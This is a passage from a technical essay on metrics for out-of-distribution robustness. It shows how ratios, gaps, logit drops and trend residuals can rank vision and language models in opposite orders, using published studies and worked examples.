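δ = share of comparisons in which the first value is higher − share in which it is lower

A δ of 0 means neither group tends to have higher values, and a δ of 1 means every value in the first group is above every value in the second. They call an absolute value below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything higher large.

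| Change | Retained | Effect | Alignment | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding augmentation | 64% → 78% | 0.370, medium | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.357, medium |
| Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 36% → 73% | 0.758, large | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.531, large |
| 224-pixel images instead of 32-pixel | 69% → 78% | 0.198, small | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.625, large |
| Omitting two early steps that shrink the image | 65% → 84% | 0.531, large | 0.18 → 0.26 | 0.361, medium |
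| VGGm-17 instead of VGGm-11 (greater depth) | 89% → 69% | 0.539, large | 0.28 → 0.25 | 0.161, small |
| ResNet-34 instead of VGGm-11 (more parameters per training image) | 87% → 63% | 0.680, large | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.340, medium |

The metrics give almost the same effect size for augmentation, and the correlation across layers gives a similar one, 0.374. The metrics differ most for resolution and depth, in opposite directions.

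Some of the pairs are less well matched than they look. ResNet-34 and VGGm-11 differ in design as well as size, and the ViT-T network was trained for 100 epochs without augmentation but only 40 with it. The eight results from each network also aren't independent, so the very small p-values in the paper overstate the evidence. For example, the 48 pairs of results comparing 32 and 224 pixels come from only six networks at each resolution.

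Harun and colleagues also ranked the factors with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions. They trained a model to predict each metric from eight factors, then used SHAP to calculate how much each factor raised or lowered each prediction. These contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. For example, if the average prediction is 71% of performance retained and the prediction for one network is 85%, SHAP might attribute 9 of the 14 extra points to the number of training classes, 6 to augmentation and −1 to depth. For each factor, they then fitted a straight line to its contributions against its values, and ranked the factors by slope.

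The number of training classes ranked first for the percentage retained and the correlation, while resolution ranked first for alignment. Among the factors that helped, augmentation ranked second for all three metrics. The ranking for alignment is the least reliable, because its model explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 62% for the percentage retained and 73% for the correlation. One likely reason is that the eight factors don't include the OOD dataset, even though alignment is much higher on easy datasets such as STL-10 than on hard ones such as aircraft.

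### Why a ratio can miss an improvement

Taking logarithms of r = 100 × a_p / a_m, the penultimate layer's OOD accuracy over the best layer's, turns the division into a subtraction:

log r = log 100 + log a_p − log a_m

When a training factor changes both accuracies, the change in log r is therefore the change in log a_p minus the change in log a_m. Written without logarithms,

new r / old r = (new a_p / old a_p) / (new a_m / old a_m)

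If both accuracies rise by half, the right-hand side is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 and r stays the same, even though the features are much more useful.

This is very nearly what happened to ViT-T on Flowers-102 when Harun and colleagues trained it with augmentation. Going from 32 to 224 pixels raised the penultimate layer's accuracy from 41.47% to 60.88%, but the percentage retained fell slightly, from 91.76% to 90.52%. Dividing each accuracy by the matching percentage recovers the accuracy of the best layer:

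- At 32 pixels, 41.47 / 0.9176 = 45.2%.
- At 224 pixels, 60.88 / 0.9052 = 67.3%.

The penultimate layer improved by a factor of 1.47 and the best layer by a factor of 1.49, so r fell by about one point despite a gain of 19 points.

The correlation across layers has the same blind spot, since multiplying every layer's OOD accuracy by the same number leaves it unchanged.

Other networks behaved differently on the same flowers:

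| Network, from 32 to 224 pixels | Penultimate layer | Best layer | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-T, augmentation | 41.5% → 60.9% | 45.2% → 67.3% | 91.8% → 90.5% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 39.2% → 62.6% | 56.7% → 73.0% | 69.2% → 85.6% |
| VGGm-11, no augmentation | 40.8% → 42.0% | 59.0% → 65.1% | 69.1% → 64.5% |
| ViT-T, no augmentation | 39.4% → 26.5% | 41.0% → 64.7% | 96.2% → 40.9% |

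Six architectures, each with and without augmentation, have published results at both resolutions. In all twelve cases, the best layer was more accurate on the flowers at the higher resolution, with relative gains of 10% to 60%. But r rose only when the penultimate layer's accuracy grew by a larger proportion than the best layer's, as it did with ResNet-18, and fell when it grew by a smaller one.

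The last row is the strongest argument for using the ratio. Without augmentation, training at 224 pixels gave ViT-T an intermediate layer that was far better at recognising flowers, but the penultimate layer lost more than half of that accuracy. Alignment rose on this dataset because ID accuracy had gone up, and only the drop in r shows how much accuracy the later layers were losing.

### Gains and losses in one average

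The comparison of 32 and 224 pixels used three architectures, each with and without augmentation. These are their averages over the eight OOD datasets:

| Network | Augmentation | OOD accuracy | Retained | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGm-17 | No | 22% → 35% | 46% → 64% | 0.10 → 0.26 |
| VGGm-17 | Yes | 36% → 52% | 66% → 89% | 0.22 → 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 17% → 40% | 41% → 81% | 0.05 → 0.26 |
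| ResNet-18 | Yes | 35% → 53% | 72% → 88% | 0.16 → 0.41 |
| ViT-T+ | No | 31% → 28% | 92% → 55% | 0.10 → 0.15 |
| ViT-T+ | Yes | 36% → 50% | 95% → 93% | 0.13 → 0.33 |

For the two convolutional networks, VGGm-17 and ResNet-18, the percentage retained rose in all 32 cases, covering every dataset with and without augmentation. For ViT-T+, it fell in 14 of 16 cases. The published effect size of 0.198 pools all three networks. Applying the formula for Cliff's delta to the published percentages reproduces this value, and leaving out ViT-T+ raises it to 0.61, about as large as the effect on alignment.

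So the explanation that Harun and colleagues give is only partly right. It fits ViT-T+ with augmentation, where OOD accuracy rose by 14 points and the ratio hardly moved. It doesn't explain the overall result, since the ratio shows a large benefit for the convolutional networks and a real loss for ViT-T+ without augmentation. The small average comes largely from combining them. (The ratio does still understate the gain for the convolutional networks. ResNet-18 with augmentation became 1.53 times as accurate on the OOD data, but r rose by a factor of only 1.23, because its best layer improved as well.)

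The large effect on alignment overstates what dividing by ID accuracy hid. For the undivided OOD accuracies of the same six networks, Cliff's delta is 0.35, a medium effect, compared with 0.198 for the percentage retained and 0.625 for alignment. The effect on alignment is larger than 0.35 because alignment multiplies OOD accuracy by ID accuracy, which rose from an average of 46% to 74%. After subtracting chance, average ID accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.6 and average OOD accuracy by about 1.5, so more than half of the rise in alignment is due to better performance on familiar classes.

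Pooling the datasets also makes the effect on OOD accuracy look smaller. Cliff's delta then compares, for example, a 224-pixel network's score on aircraft with a 32-pixel network's score on STL-10, where almost any network does better. When each network is compared only with its counterpart on the same dataset, accuracy rose with resolution in 43 of 48 cases, and all five decreases were for ViT-T+ without augmentation. Resolution therefore affects OOD accuracy more consistently than any of these effect sizes suggests, at least for networks with augmentation.

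### Depth and the amount of data

Depth shows the opposite pattern. Going from VGGm-11 to VGGm-17 cut the percentage retained from 89.19% to 69.41%, while alignment fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. The formula for r explains the drop in percentage retained. On Flowers-102 at 32 pixels with augmentation, the penultimate layer's accuracy, which is the numerator, was 56.5% in the shallower network and 40.9% in the deeper one. The best layer's accuracy, which is the denominator, was almost the same in both, at 65.3% and 66.0%, so it did not offset the drop in the numerator.

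Depth lowered OOD accuracy even though its effect on alignment was small. Over the four versions of each network trained on the full 100 ImageNet classes, average OOD accuracy was 44% for the shallower network and 36% for the deeper one. ID accuracy rose by nearly two points, which offset a little of the loss, and the wide spread between datasets makes any difference in alignment look small on Cliff's delta. Someone who wanted features for a new task and looked only at alignment could easily pick the deeper network and lose eight points of OOD accuracy.

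The amount of training data is a second case in which the percentage retained misses an improvement. Harun and colleagues kept the number of classes at 100 and increased the pictures per class from 100 to 700. The percentage retained fell from 80% to 77%, which suggests that more data made no difference or did slight harm. Alignment more than doubled, from 0.08 to 0.19. Much of that increase again came from higher ID accuracy, but after dividing that out, OOD accuracy still rose from roughly 28 to 35 points above chance. The extra pictures therefore did help, though Harun and colleagues are still right that extra classes help more, since going from 10 to 100 classes roughly tripled the OOD accuracy above chance.

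### What the ratio does well

The cancellation is useful for measuring the tunnel effect itself. To tell whether later layers damage the features, a researcher needs to remove the effect of anything that makes all the layers better or worse together, and dividing by the best layer's performance does this.

Dividing also has a practical benefit in this experiment. Harun and colleagues resized the test images as well as the training images, so a network trained at 32 pixels was tested only on 32-pixel versions of the flowers and birds. A 224-pixel image has 49 times as many pixels, and details such as petal shape may not be visible in the smaller one. Higher resolution may therefore raise raw OOD accuracy both by improving the features learned in training and by adding information to the test images. The ratio compares two layers that received the same image, which removes much of the effect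 of that added information.

CIFAR-100 offers a rough way to separate the two. Its pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, so enlarging them to 224 adds no detail. Working backwards from the published alignment scores gives a rise for ResNet-18 with augmentation from about 42% on CIFAR-100 to about 57% when it was trained and tested at the higher resolution. More detailed test pictures can't explain that gain. For ViT-T with augmentation, the same calculation gives a rise of only about three points, compared with 19 on the flowers, so much of its improvement on the flowers may have come from the extra detail in those pictures.

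This check doesn't prove that the gain comes from training alone. A larger picture also gives a network more places to compute features, even if the extra pixels are only interpolated. For example, ViT-T divides a 32-pixel picture into 16 patches and a 224-pixel one into 784. A better experiment would shrink every OOD picture in all eight datasets to 32 pixels, then enlarge it again before giving it to the 224-pixel network. Comparing the results with those on full-detail pictures would show how much the detail affects the scores.

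### Choosing the best layer

Calculating the denominator a_m requires knowing which layer is best, which Harun and colleagues determine from accuracy on the OOD test set. This is acceptable for diagnosing a tunnel, but it doesn't show what accuracy someone could expect if they chose a layer in advance. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) calls gains measured this way "oracle" gains, because finding them requires the test results.

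Sampling error inflates a_m more when the test set is smaller. The smallest test set, NINCO, has 1,176 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. An error of that size can lower a true r of 100% to 98%, but it can't explain the 41% average for ResNet-18 without augmentation at 32 pixels. The problem matters most for networks with weak tunnels, and Harun and colleagues partly allow for it by treating an r of 95% or more as no tunnel.

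A fairer procedure is to choose the layer using one set of labelled OOD examples and score it on another. Uselis and Oh did this for several shifts, including changes in the mix of groups. With probes trained only on ID data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was 56.0% at the penultimate layer and 82.0% at the selected layer, so the penultimate layer retained 68% of the selected layer's accuracy. On Waterbirds, the accuracies were 79.4% and 87.1%, or 91% retained. Choosing the layer still required OOD labels, and it would be hard to choose without them because the best layer varied between datasets.

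If the layer is chosen on one set of data and scored on another, r can exceed 100%, because the chosen layer may be less accurate than the penultimate one. It can also exceed 100% if the penultimate layer isn't a candidate, as in Uselis and Oh's experiments. In one of their tests, with probes trained on OOD data, the best earlier layer of a ViT was 0.2 points less accurate than the penultimate layer on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. A value slightly over 100% is then valid and means that using an earlier layer brought no improvement.

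When the new task has its own training set, researchers can choose a layer using part of that set, without using the test set. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) select several layers this way in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*. They fit a simple linear model to each layer's features on a sample of the target's training data, then choose the layer that best combines low error with features that vary evenly in all directions. They choose each further layer by how well it predicts the error left by those already selected. Their classifier combines several layers, so its accuracy can't directly replace a_m, the accuracy of one layer, but the same data split would work for choosing a single layer.

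The value of r also depends on where researchers place their probes. A transformer layer contains several steps, and most studies probe only its final output. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points inside each layer, in 15 vision models and on 18 datasets. On average, choosing the best layer but probing only its final output recovered only 31.9% of the gain from choosing both the layer and the point inside it. For a ViT with 307 million parameters, the usual probe averaged 66.0% and the best location for each dataset averaged 70.4%, so r is 94%. If they had probed only layer outputs, the denominator of r would have been the same or lower, so the model would have looked at least as good.

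Using a fixed location avoids the search. For vision models, Odonnat and colleagues suggest a point inside the last layer, just after its nonlinear step, which recovered 41.9% of the available gain. For language models, a point 60% of the way through the network recovered 86.0%. They chose both locations after seeing the evaluation results, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic for new models and datasets.

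The best layer can also move as the data change. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found that the last layers of a pretrained ViT did worse relative to the middle ones as the shift grew. After they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, so that the data were no longer OOD, the last layers were the best again. The larger study that followed trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on damaged ones. As the damage increased, the best layer moved earlier and the gain from using it grew. r can therefore fall from one dataset to another because the shift is larger, even if the network is the same, which is why Harun and colleagues needed the same eight OOD datasets for both resolutions.

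## When ratios, differences and residuals give opposite answers

Suppose model A scores 60% on an ID test set and 42% on an OOD one, while model B scores 90% and 67.5%. Both tests have so many classes that chance accuracy is close to zero. B is better on both, but whether it is also more robust depends on the calculation:

| Measure | A | B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOD accuracy | 42% | 67.5% | B |
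| OOD accuracy as a share of ID accuracy | 70% | 75% | B |
| Gap between ID and OOD accuracy | 18 points | 22.5 points | A |
| Drop in logits | 0.73 | 1.47 | A |
| OOD error as a multiple of ID error | 1.45 | 3.25 | A |

B is the better choice for anyone who only needs correct labels for the OOD images. The disagreement between the metrics matters to researchers who want to know whether what distinguishes B from A, such as a new training method, makes models more robust.

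### Where the measures disagree

The measures differ in how much they demand of a model with higher ID accuracy. If B's ID accuracy stays at 90%, these are the OOD accuracies at which it would tie with A:

| Measure | Condition for a tie | B's OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OOD accuracy | Same as A's | 42% |
| Ratio of accuracies | 0.70 × 90% | 63% |
| Gap | 90% − 18 points | 72% |
| Drop in logits | 48% of B's ID odds of 9 to 1 | 81.3% |
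| Ratio of errors | 1.45 × 10% error | 85.5% |

B's actual 67.5% is above 63% and below 72%, so B beats A on the ratio of accuracies but loses on the gap. At 75%, B would also beat A on the gap, but would still lose on the last two measures.

The order of these thresholds isn't specific to the example. Let a be A's ID accuracy and b its OOD accuracy, with b lower than a. On a plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, the models that tie with A on a given measure form a line or curve through A's point:

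- Models with the same ratio of accuracies lie on a line with slope b/a, which is less than 1.
- Models with the same gap lie on a line with slope 1.
- Models with the same ratio of errors lie on a line with slope (1 − b)/(1 − a), which is more than 1.

To the right of A, where the models with higher ID accuracy are, the steeper line is always the higher one. For such a model, with ID accuracy x and OOD accuracy y, the ratio of accuracies and the gap disagree exactly when

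(b/a) × x < y < x − (a − b)

and the gap and the ratio of errors disagree exactly when

x − (a − b) < y < 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

Models with the same drop in logits as A lie on a curve that bends upwards, from 0% on both axes through A's point to 100% on both. To the right of A, this curve is above the line for the ratio of accuracies and below the line for the ratio of errors. The curve for probits does the same. If a and b add up to at least 100%, as they do here, the logit curve is also above the line for the gap there.

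So the disagreements are predictable. If the model with higher ID accuracy retains a smaller share of that accuracy OOD, it must also have the larger gap, the larger drop in logits and the larger ratio of errors. If its ratio of errors is smaller, it must also do better on every other metric in the table.

Effective robustness, the residual from a trend fitted to a set of baseline models, can favour either A or B. On the logit scale, B is 1.79 above A in ID accuracy and 1.05 above it in OOD accuracy. B therefore has the higher residual if the trend's slope is less than 1.05 / 1.79, or 0.59, and A does if the slope is greater. We can't work out the slope from the scores of A and B alone, because it depends on the baseline models.

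### Interactions and the scale of measurement

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Whether model A is more robust than model B is a question about an interaction, because it depends on whether changing the test set affects one model more than the other.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that the answer to such a question can depend on the scale. In his hypothetical memory experiment, people answer questions after 5 seconds or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls further under the second condition. The researcher wants to know whether people also forget faster there, in the sense that the stored information loses quality faster, but nobody knows exactly how that quality translates into correct answers. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating the two. With two of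 them, forgetting is faster under the second condition, with the third it is equally fast under both, and with the fourth it is slower under the second.

Three scales are enough to do the same to A and B:

| Scale | A's drop | B's drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.180 | 0.225 |
| Square root of accuracy | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Natural logarithm of accuracy | 0.357 | 0.288 |

All three scales put accuracies in the same order but space them differently. Differences on the logarithmic scale give the same ranking as ratios of accuracies, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

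Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. B has the higher OOD accuracy on any scale that preserves order. Loftus also showed that no such change of scale can remove an interaction if it is a crossover, meaning that the models change order between tests, or that one model does worse on the new data while the other does better. If A had scored 70% on the OOD test, it would have been ahead of B on that test and behind on the ID test, whatever the scale. A would then be ahead on every measure in the first table and have the higher residual from any rising trend.

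Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes if it is from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is from 60 to 70 km/h. They surveyed psychology students and faculty, textbooks and published papers, and found that psychologists were generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's paper.

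They also describe a case in which an interaction is inevitable. After a long enough delay people recall almost nothing, however well they learned the material, so those who started with higher scores have to lose more. Similarly, if a shift damages the images enough to reduce every model to chance, a model that started at 90% loses about 30 points more than one that started at 60%, simply because it started higher.

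Sometimes the purpose determines which scale to use. For example, a driver who wants to arrive sooner cares about minutes. Researchers who use "robustness" to mean a general property of a model have no such unit, so a claim that model A is more robust than model B is incomplete unless they specify the scale.

### A correlation that changes sign

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Jesse Ponnock reports a real case in which a ratio and a residual lead to opposite conclusions. The study concerns vision transformers, whose attention maps record how much each patch of a picture draws on the other patches. Ponnock first trained a teacher network to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, without using labels. The study then compares three ways of training a classifier for 100 ImageNet classes:

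- Training from scratch starts with random weights and doesn't use the teacher.
- Fine-tuning starts with the teacher's weights.
- Attention distillation starts with random weights, and trains the network to copy the teacher's attention maps while it learns the labels.

Each method had three runs with different random seeds. Training stopped when ID accuracy had gone 25 epochs (passes through the training data) without a gain of more than 0.1 points. The distilled networks copied the attention maps almost perfectly. Late in training, they improved so slowly that chance fluctuations largely determined when training stopped, and their three runs ended at epochs 145, 220 and 290.

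To measure robustness, Ponnock divided OOD accuracy by ID accuracy on the same classes and averaged the result over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. Ponnock calls this average "effective robustness", but notes that Taori and colleagues use the name for a residual. Across 15 distilled networks, the average ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with the epoch at which training stopped. Twelve of the 15 were trained with an additional penalty that made their attention more varied, but the correlation was almost the same (0.974) across the nine runs that stopped before the end of their schedule.

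With residuals from a fitted trend, the correlation was negative (−0.56 to −0.85). Using residuals also changed the comparison between methods. Positive numbers in the table below mean that the fine-tuned network was more robust than the distilled one with the same seed. The residuals are in probit units.

| Distilled run stopped at | Difference in ratio | Difference in residual, trend fitted to all 24 models | Difference in residual, trend fitted to fine-tuned and scratch models |
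| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 145 | +5.8 points | −0.018 | −0.084 |
| Epoch 220 | +3.2 points | −0.012 | −0.046 |
| Epoch 290 | +1.8 points | +0.053 | +0.042 |

Fine-tuning always has the better ratio, though distillation gradually catches up. But distillation has the better residual in the first two rows and the worse one in the third.

The published scores for ImageNet-V2 show how this can happen. Multiplying each ratio by ID accuracy recovers the OOD accuracy, and a probit trend fitted to the three fine-tuned and three scratch networks gives the expected OOD accuracy:

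| Distilled run stopped at | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Ratio | Expected OOD accuracy | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 145 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.9% | 67.8% | +2.2 points |
| Epoch 220 | 86.1% | 75.0% | 87.1% | 74.4% | +0.6 points |
| Epoch 290 | 88.0% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 78.0% | −1.1 points |

From the first run to the last, ID accuracy rises by 5.6 points and OOD accuracy by 6.9. The ratio goes up because OOD accuracy grows by the larger proportion. But the trend predicts a 10.2-point rise in OOD accuracy for that gain in ID accuracy, so the residual goes down.

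A small gain in ID accuracy raises the ratio if OOD accuracy rises by more than y/x points per ID point, where x and y are the model's current ID and OOD accuracies. It raises the residual only if OOD accuracy rises by more than the slope of the trend. Here y/x is about 0.86, the trend's average slope is about 1.8, and OOD accuracy rose by about 1.2 points per ID point, so the ratio rose and the residual fell. The same would have happened at any rate between 0.86 and 1.8.

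The residuals may not be the better guide, because the six baseline models in this fit form two tight clusters, at about 85% and 89% ID accuracy. The slope of the line therefore mostly reflects the difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning. If starting from the teacher's weights itself makes a network more robust, the line is steeper than it would be for ordinary models, and late distilled runs look worse than they should.

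Ponnock is also cautious about the residuals, partly because the models' ID accuracies are so close together. The check was added at final review and wasn't preregistered. Still, the correlation was negative in every usable fit, so the +0.978 can't support a general claim that longer training made these networks more robust.

### Equal ID accuracy and completed training

When two models have the same ID accuracy, every measure in this section ranks them by OOD accuracy, so the measures agree on any single OOD test set. Averages over several test sets can still differ, because the measures weight the sets differently. Ponnock saved each network every five epochs and could therefore compare a fine-tuned and a distilled network at nearly equal ID accuracy.

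At the accuracies where the distilled runs had originally stopped, fine-tuning was ahead on the ratio by 2.4 points for the first seed, behind by 1.5 for the second and ahead by 0.5 for the third. At the highest accuracy both methods reached, about 88%, the differences were +0.4, −0.3 and +0.5 points, all within the one-point threshold that Ponnock had set in advance for a meaningful gap.

In a second test, Ponnock removed the stopping rule and repeated the three distilled runs with the same seeds for all 300 epochs. The new runs matched the old ones exactly up to the point where the old ones had stopped. Fine-tuning's lead on the ratio fell from 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1. The distilled networks' ID accuracies were now within about one point of the fine-tuned networks', so the choice between a ratio and a residual matters much less here.

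This is good evidence that most of the original gap in the ratio came from stopping the distilled networks early. The average difference is small, but results varied between test sets. After full training, fine-tuning was still ahead by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A, while distillation was ahead on ImageNet-R for all three seeds. On artificially damaged images, the one fine-tuned network that Ponnock tested kept 75% of its accuracy, and the fully trained distilled networks kept about 71%. The study used only three seeds per method, one teacher, one dataset and one type of network, and Ponnock doesn't claim that the sizes of these gaps would carry over to larger models.

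### Is a ratio independent of absolute performance?

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that find objects named in text. It divides a detector's score on damaged photographs by its score on clean ones and calls the result relative robustness. The paper describes this ratio as "independent of absolute performance" and says that it therefore allows comparisons between models and datasets.

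Among real detectors, the ratio tends to rise with the clean score. Pathak and colleagues report a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and relative robustness. In their published scores for pixelated photographs, the correlation between clean score and ratio is about 0.5 over the 31 detectors not marked as fine-tuned. The ratio is independent of the clean score only in the algebraic sense that halving both scores leaves it unchanged.

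Individual detectors can depart a long way from this pattern. Scores here are mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding objects and labelling them correctly:

| Detector | Clean score | Pixelated score | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIBER-B | 49.5 | 30.8 | 62% |
| FIBER-B, fine-tuned on RefCOCO | 15.5 | 10.9 | 70% |
| GLEE-Plus, first training stage | 44.0 | 36.2 | 82% |
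| GLEE-Plus, second training stage | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |

Fine-tuning on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each refer to one object in a picture, made FIBER-B much worse on both kinds of photograph and raised its ratio. The second stage of training made GLEE-Plus better on both and lowered its ratio. In each pair, the detector with the lower ratio is more useful on pixelated photographs.

If the ratio correlates with accuracy, dividing by the clean score hasn't removed accuracy as a confounder. To tell whether a design is more robust than others of its accuracy, one still has to compare detectors with similar clean scores or fit a trend. The correlation doesn't prove that the ratio is a bad measure, because larger networks may be both more accurate and more robust, and any good measure of robustness would then rise with accuracy.

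### Performance and consistency in language models

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely follows from being good at a task. They asked nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the output and the amount of meaningless text around the question. These changes are much milder than moving a model to a new hospital. Their main measure is output consistency, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer all 24 times.

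Average performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. A second measure, the performance drop rate, ranked the datasets in the same order, with robustness lowest on the hardest dataset, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and highest on the easiest, IMDB (film reviews). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately.

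Part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency is automatic, because a model that is always right always gives the same answer. To allow for this, the paper calculates how consistent a model would be if each of its 24 answers were right or wrong independently of the others. On IMDB this gives 33% to 54%, while the models' actual consistency was 81% to 94%. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a hard question usually stays hard when reworded. A model's mistakes are therefore concentrated on certain questions, which is enough to make it more consistent than the calculation assumes.

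Models that perform equally well can also differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but their consistency was 78% and 56% respectively. Measuring robustness separately is therefore worthwhile for somebody choosing between them.

A model can also be consistent because it always fails. ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies when the table's format or the wording changes. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest performance (47%) but lower robustness (59%).

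The drop rate has an ambiguous denominator. The paper's text describes a drop relative to the original score, but the printed formula divides by the score after the change. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the text's definition gives 1 − 60/80, or a drop of 25%, and the printed formula gives 1 − 80/60, or −33%. Each version is undefined when its denominator is zero, which can easily happen if one calculates the rate for a single question, where the score is either 0 or 1.

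### Correlations between ratios

In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson noticed that two ratios can be correlated just because they share a denominator. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, G. Udny Yule's textbook, illustrates this with measurements of three human bones. Measurements grouped in threes at random are unrelated, but dividing the first two in each group by the third produces two ratios that tend to rise and fall together.

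For three unrelated quantities X₁, X₂ and X₃, the correlation between X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃ is approximately

v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²) × (v₂² + v₃²))

where v is each quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. If all three v's are equal, the result is 0.5.

This can affect studies that divide two OOD scores by the same ID score. Suppose accuracy in fog and accuracy on sketches are unrelated to each other and to ID accuracy. The two percentages retained could still have a correlation of 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that robustness to fog carries over to sketches. The effect is much smaller if ID accuracy varies little. With a v of 2% for ID accuracy and 10% for each OOD score, the formula gives only 0.04. Subtracting instead of dividing doesn't solve the problem, because both gaps still include the same ID score.

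A ratio can also be correlated with its own denominator. If OOD and ID accuracy are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy and ID accuracy itself is about −0.7. The correlation is positive for the detectors that Pathak and colleagues tested, so this artefact can't have produced their result. The ratio rises with the clean score only if a detector with a 1% higher clean score tends to score more than 1% higher on damaged photographs.

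The percentage retained and ID/OOD alignment that Harun and colleagues use raise the same concern, because both have the penultimate layer's OOD accuracy in the numerator. When both metrics rise with augmentation, the two increases partly reflect the same change in that accuracy.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to state the denominator every time, which would have prevented the confusion over the drop rate. This doesn't settle which denominator to use, and A and B still come out in opposite orders.

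Publishing every pair of ID and OOD accuracies, ideally as a plot, lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer, but somebody still has to interpret the pairs. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 networks under each of several conditions, and considered 40 pairs per condition too many and too noisy to analyse directly.

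Researchers can also report several scales and check whether the conclusion holds on all of them. Because the thresholds for A and B always fall in the same order, the ratio of errors and the ratio of accuracies are enough to cover gaps, logits and probits as well. If the model with higher ID accuracy has the smaller ratio of errors, it is ahead on all of these measures, and if it has the smaller ratio of accuracies, it is behind on all of them. When neither is true, the ranking depends on the scale. Reporting several scales also lets researchers emphasise the most flattering one, unless they choose a main measure before seeing the results.

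Comparing models at equal ID accuracy removes the disagreement for a single OOD test set, but it requires models whose accuracies overlap. To match A at 60%, a researcher would have to stop training B early or shrink its training set, and would then be evaluating a model that nobody intends to use. Models with the same accuracy can also be at different stages of training. Ponnock compared two fine-tuned networks with ID accuracies of 87.1% and 87.2%, one partway through its schedule and one at the end, and their ratios differed by 2.0 points. The ratios are also noisy. At 82.5% ID accuracy, they ranged from 43.7% to 48.0% across the three distilled runs, so a single-seed comparison could have favoured either method. If the models have different training data, the result also depends on which ID test set the researchers use for matching, as Shi and colleagues' reversal showed.

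Confidence intervals show whether a difference between ratios is larger than sampling error. For separate ID and OOD test sets, the standard error (SE) of a ratio r = y/x is approximately

SE(r) = r × √((SE(y)/y)² + (SE(x)/x)²)

With 1,000 images in each test set, A's ratio is 70% ± 6.2 points at 95% confidence, and B's is 75% ± 3.6 points. If the two models are tested on separate samples of images, the uncertainty in the difference is about 7.2 points, so B's 5-point lead could easily be chance. With 10,000 images per set, the uncertainty would be 2.3 points. Testing both models on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, but the calculation requires each model's result on every image. Ponnock did this calculation by drawing 10,000 random resamples of the images and recalculating the ratios each time.

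The approximation fails when the denominator could plausibly be zero, which can happen after subtracting chance from a weak model's accuracy. Fieller's theorem, a more exact method for the ratio of two averages, can then give an interval with no upper or lower limit. Intervals based on resampled images leave out the variation between training runs. In Ponnock's study, that variation changed the distilled networks' ratio by about four points.

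Another option is to report one score for overall improvement and another for how close the ID and OOD accuracies are. Baranger and Maison do this for networks that recognise short spoken commands, comparing networks trained on recordings with added noise to the same networks trained on clean ones. In their formulas, x and y are ID and OOD accuracy after clean training, and x′ and y′ are the accuracies after the new training:

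F = average of (x′ − x) + (y′ − y)

R = average of |x − y| / |x′ − y′|, minus 1

They call F "fairness" and R "robustness". A positive F means that total accuracy rose, and a positive R usually means that the gap shrank. Replacing A with B gives an F of +0.56 and an R of −0.20, so total accuracy rises a lot but the gap widens. The two scores together show this trade-off, which neither the ratio nor the gap shows alone.

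However, a loss of ID accuracy can raise R. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by other speakers, training with environmental noise gave an F of −0.06 and an R of 30.41. The networks had become less accurate overall. R was probably this high because one or a few networks ended with almost no gap, which makes their ratios enormous, rather than because gaps generally shrank to about a thirtieth. If the gap stayed the same for 39 of the 40 networks, the last one could produce the whole result with a fall in its gap from 10 points to 0.008 points, or about two of the 28,000 recordings. Dividing the average old gap by the average new one would make R much less sensitive to networks with tiny gaps.

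R also penalises any difference between the two accuracies, even when OOD accuracy is higher. On another set of recordings, containing only the ten digits, the lowest error rate after clean training was 0.4%, compared with 2.7% on the ID test. When a network is already more accurate on the digits than on its ID test, making fewer mistakes on the digits lowers its R.
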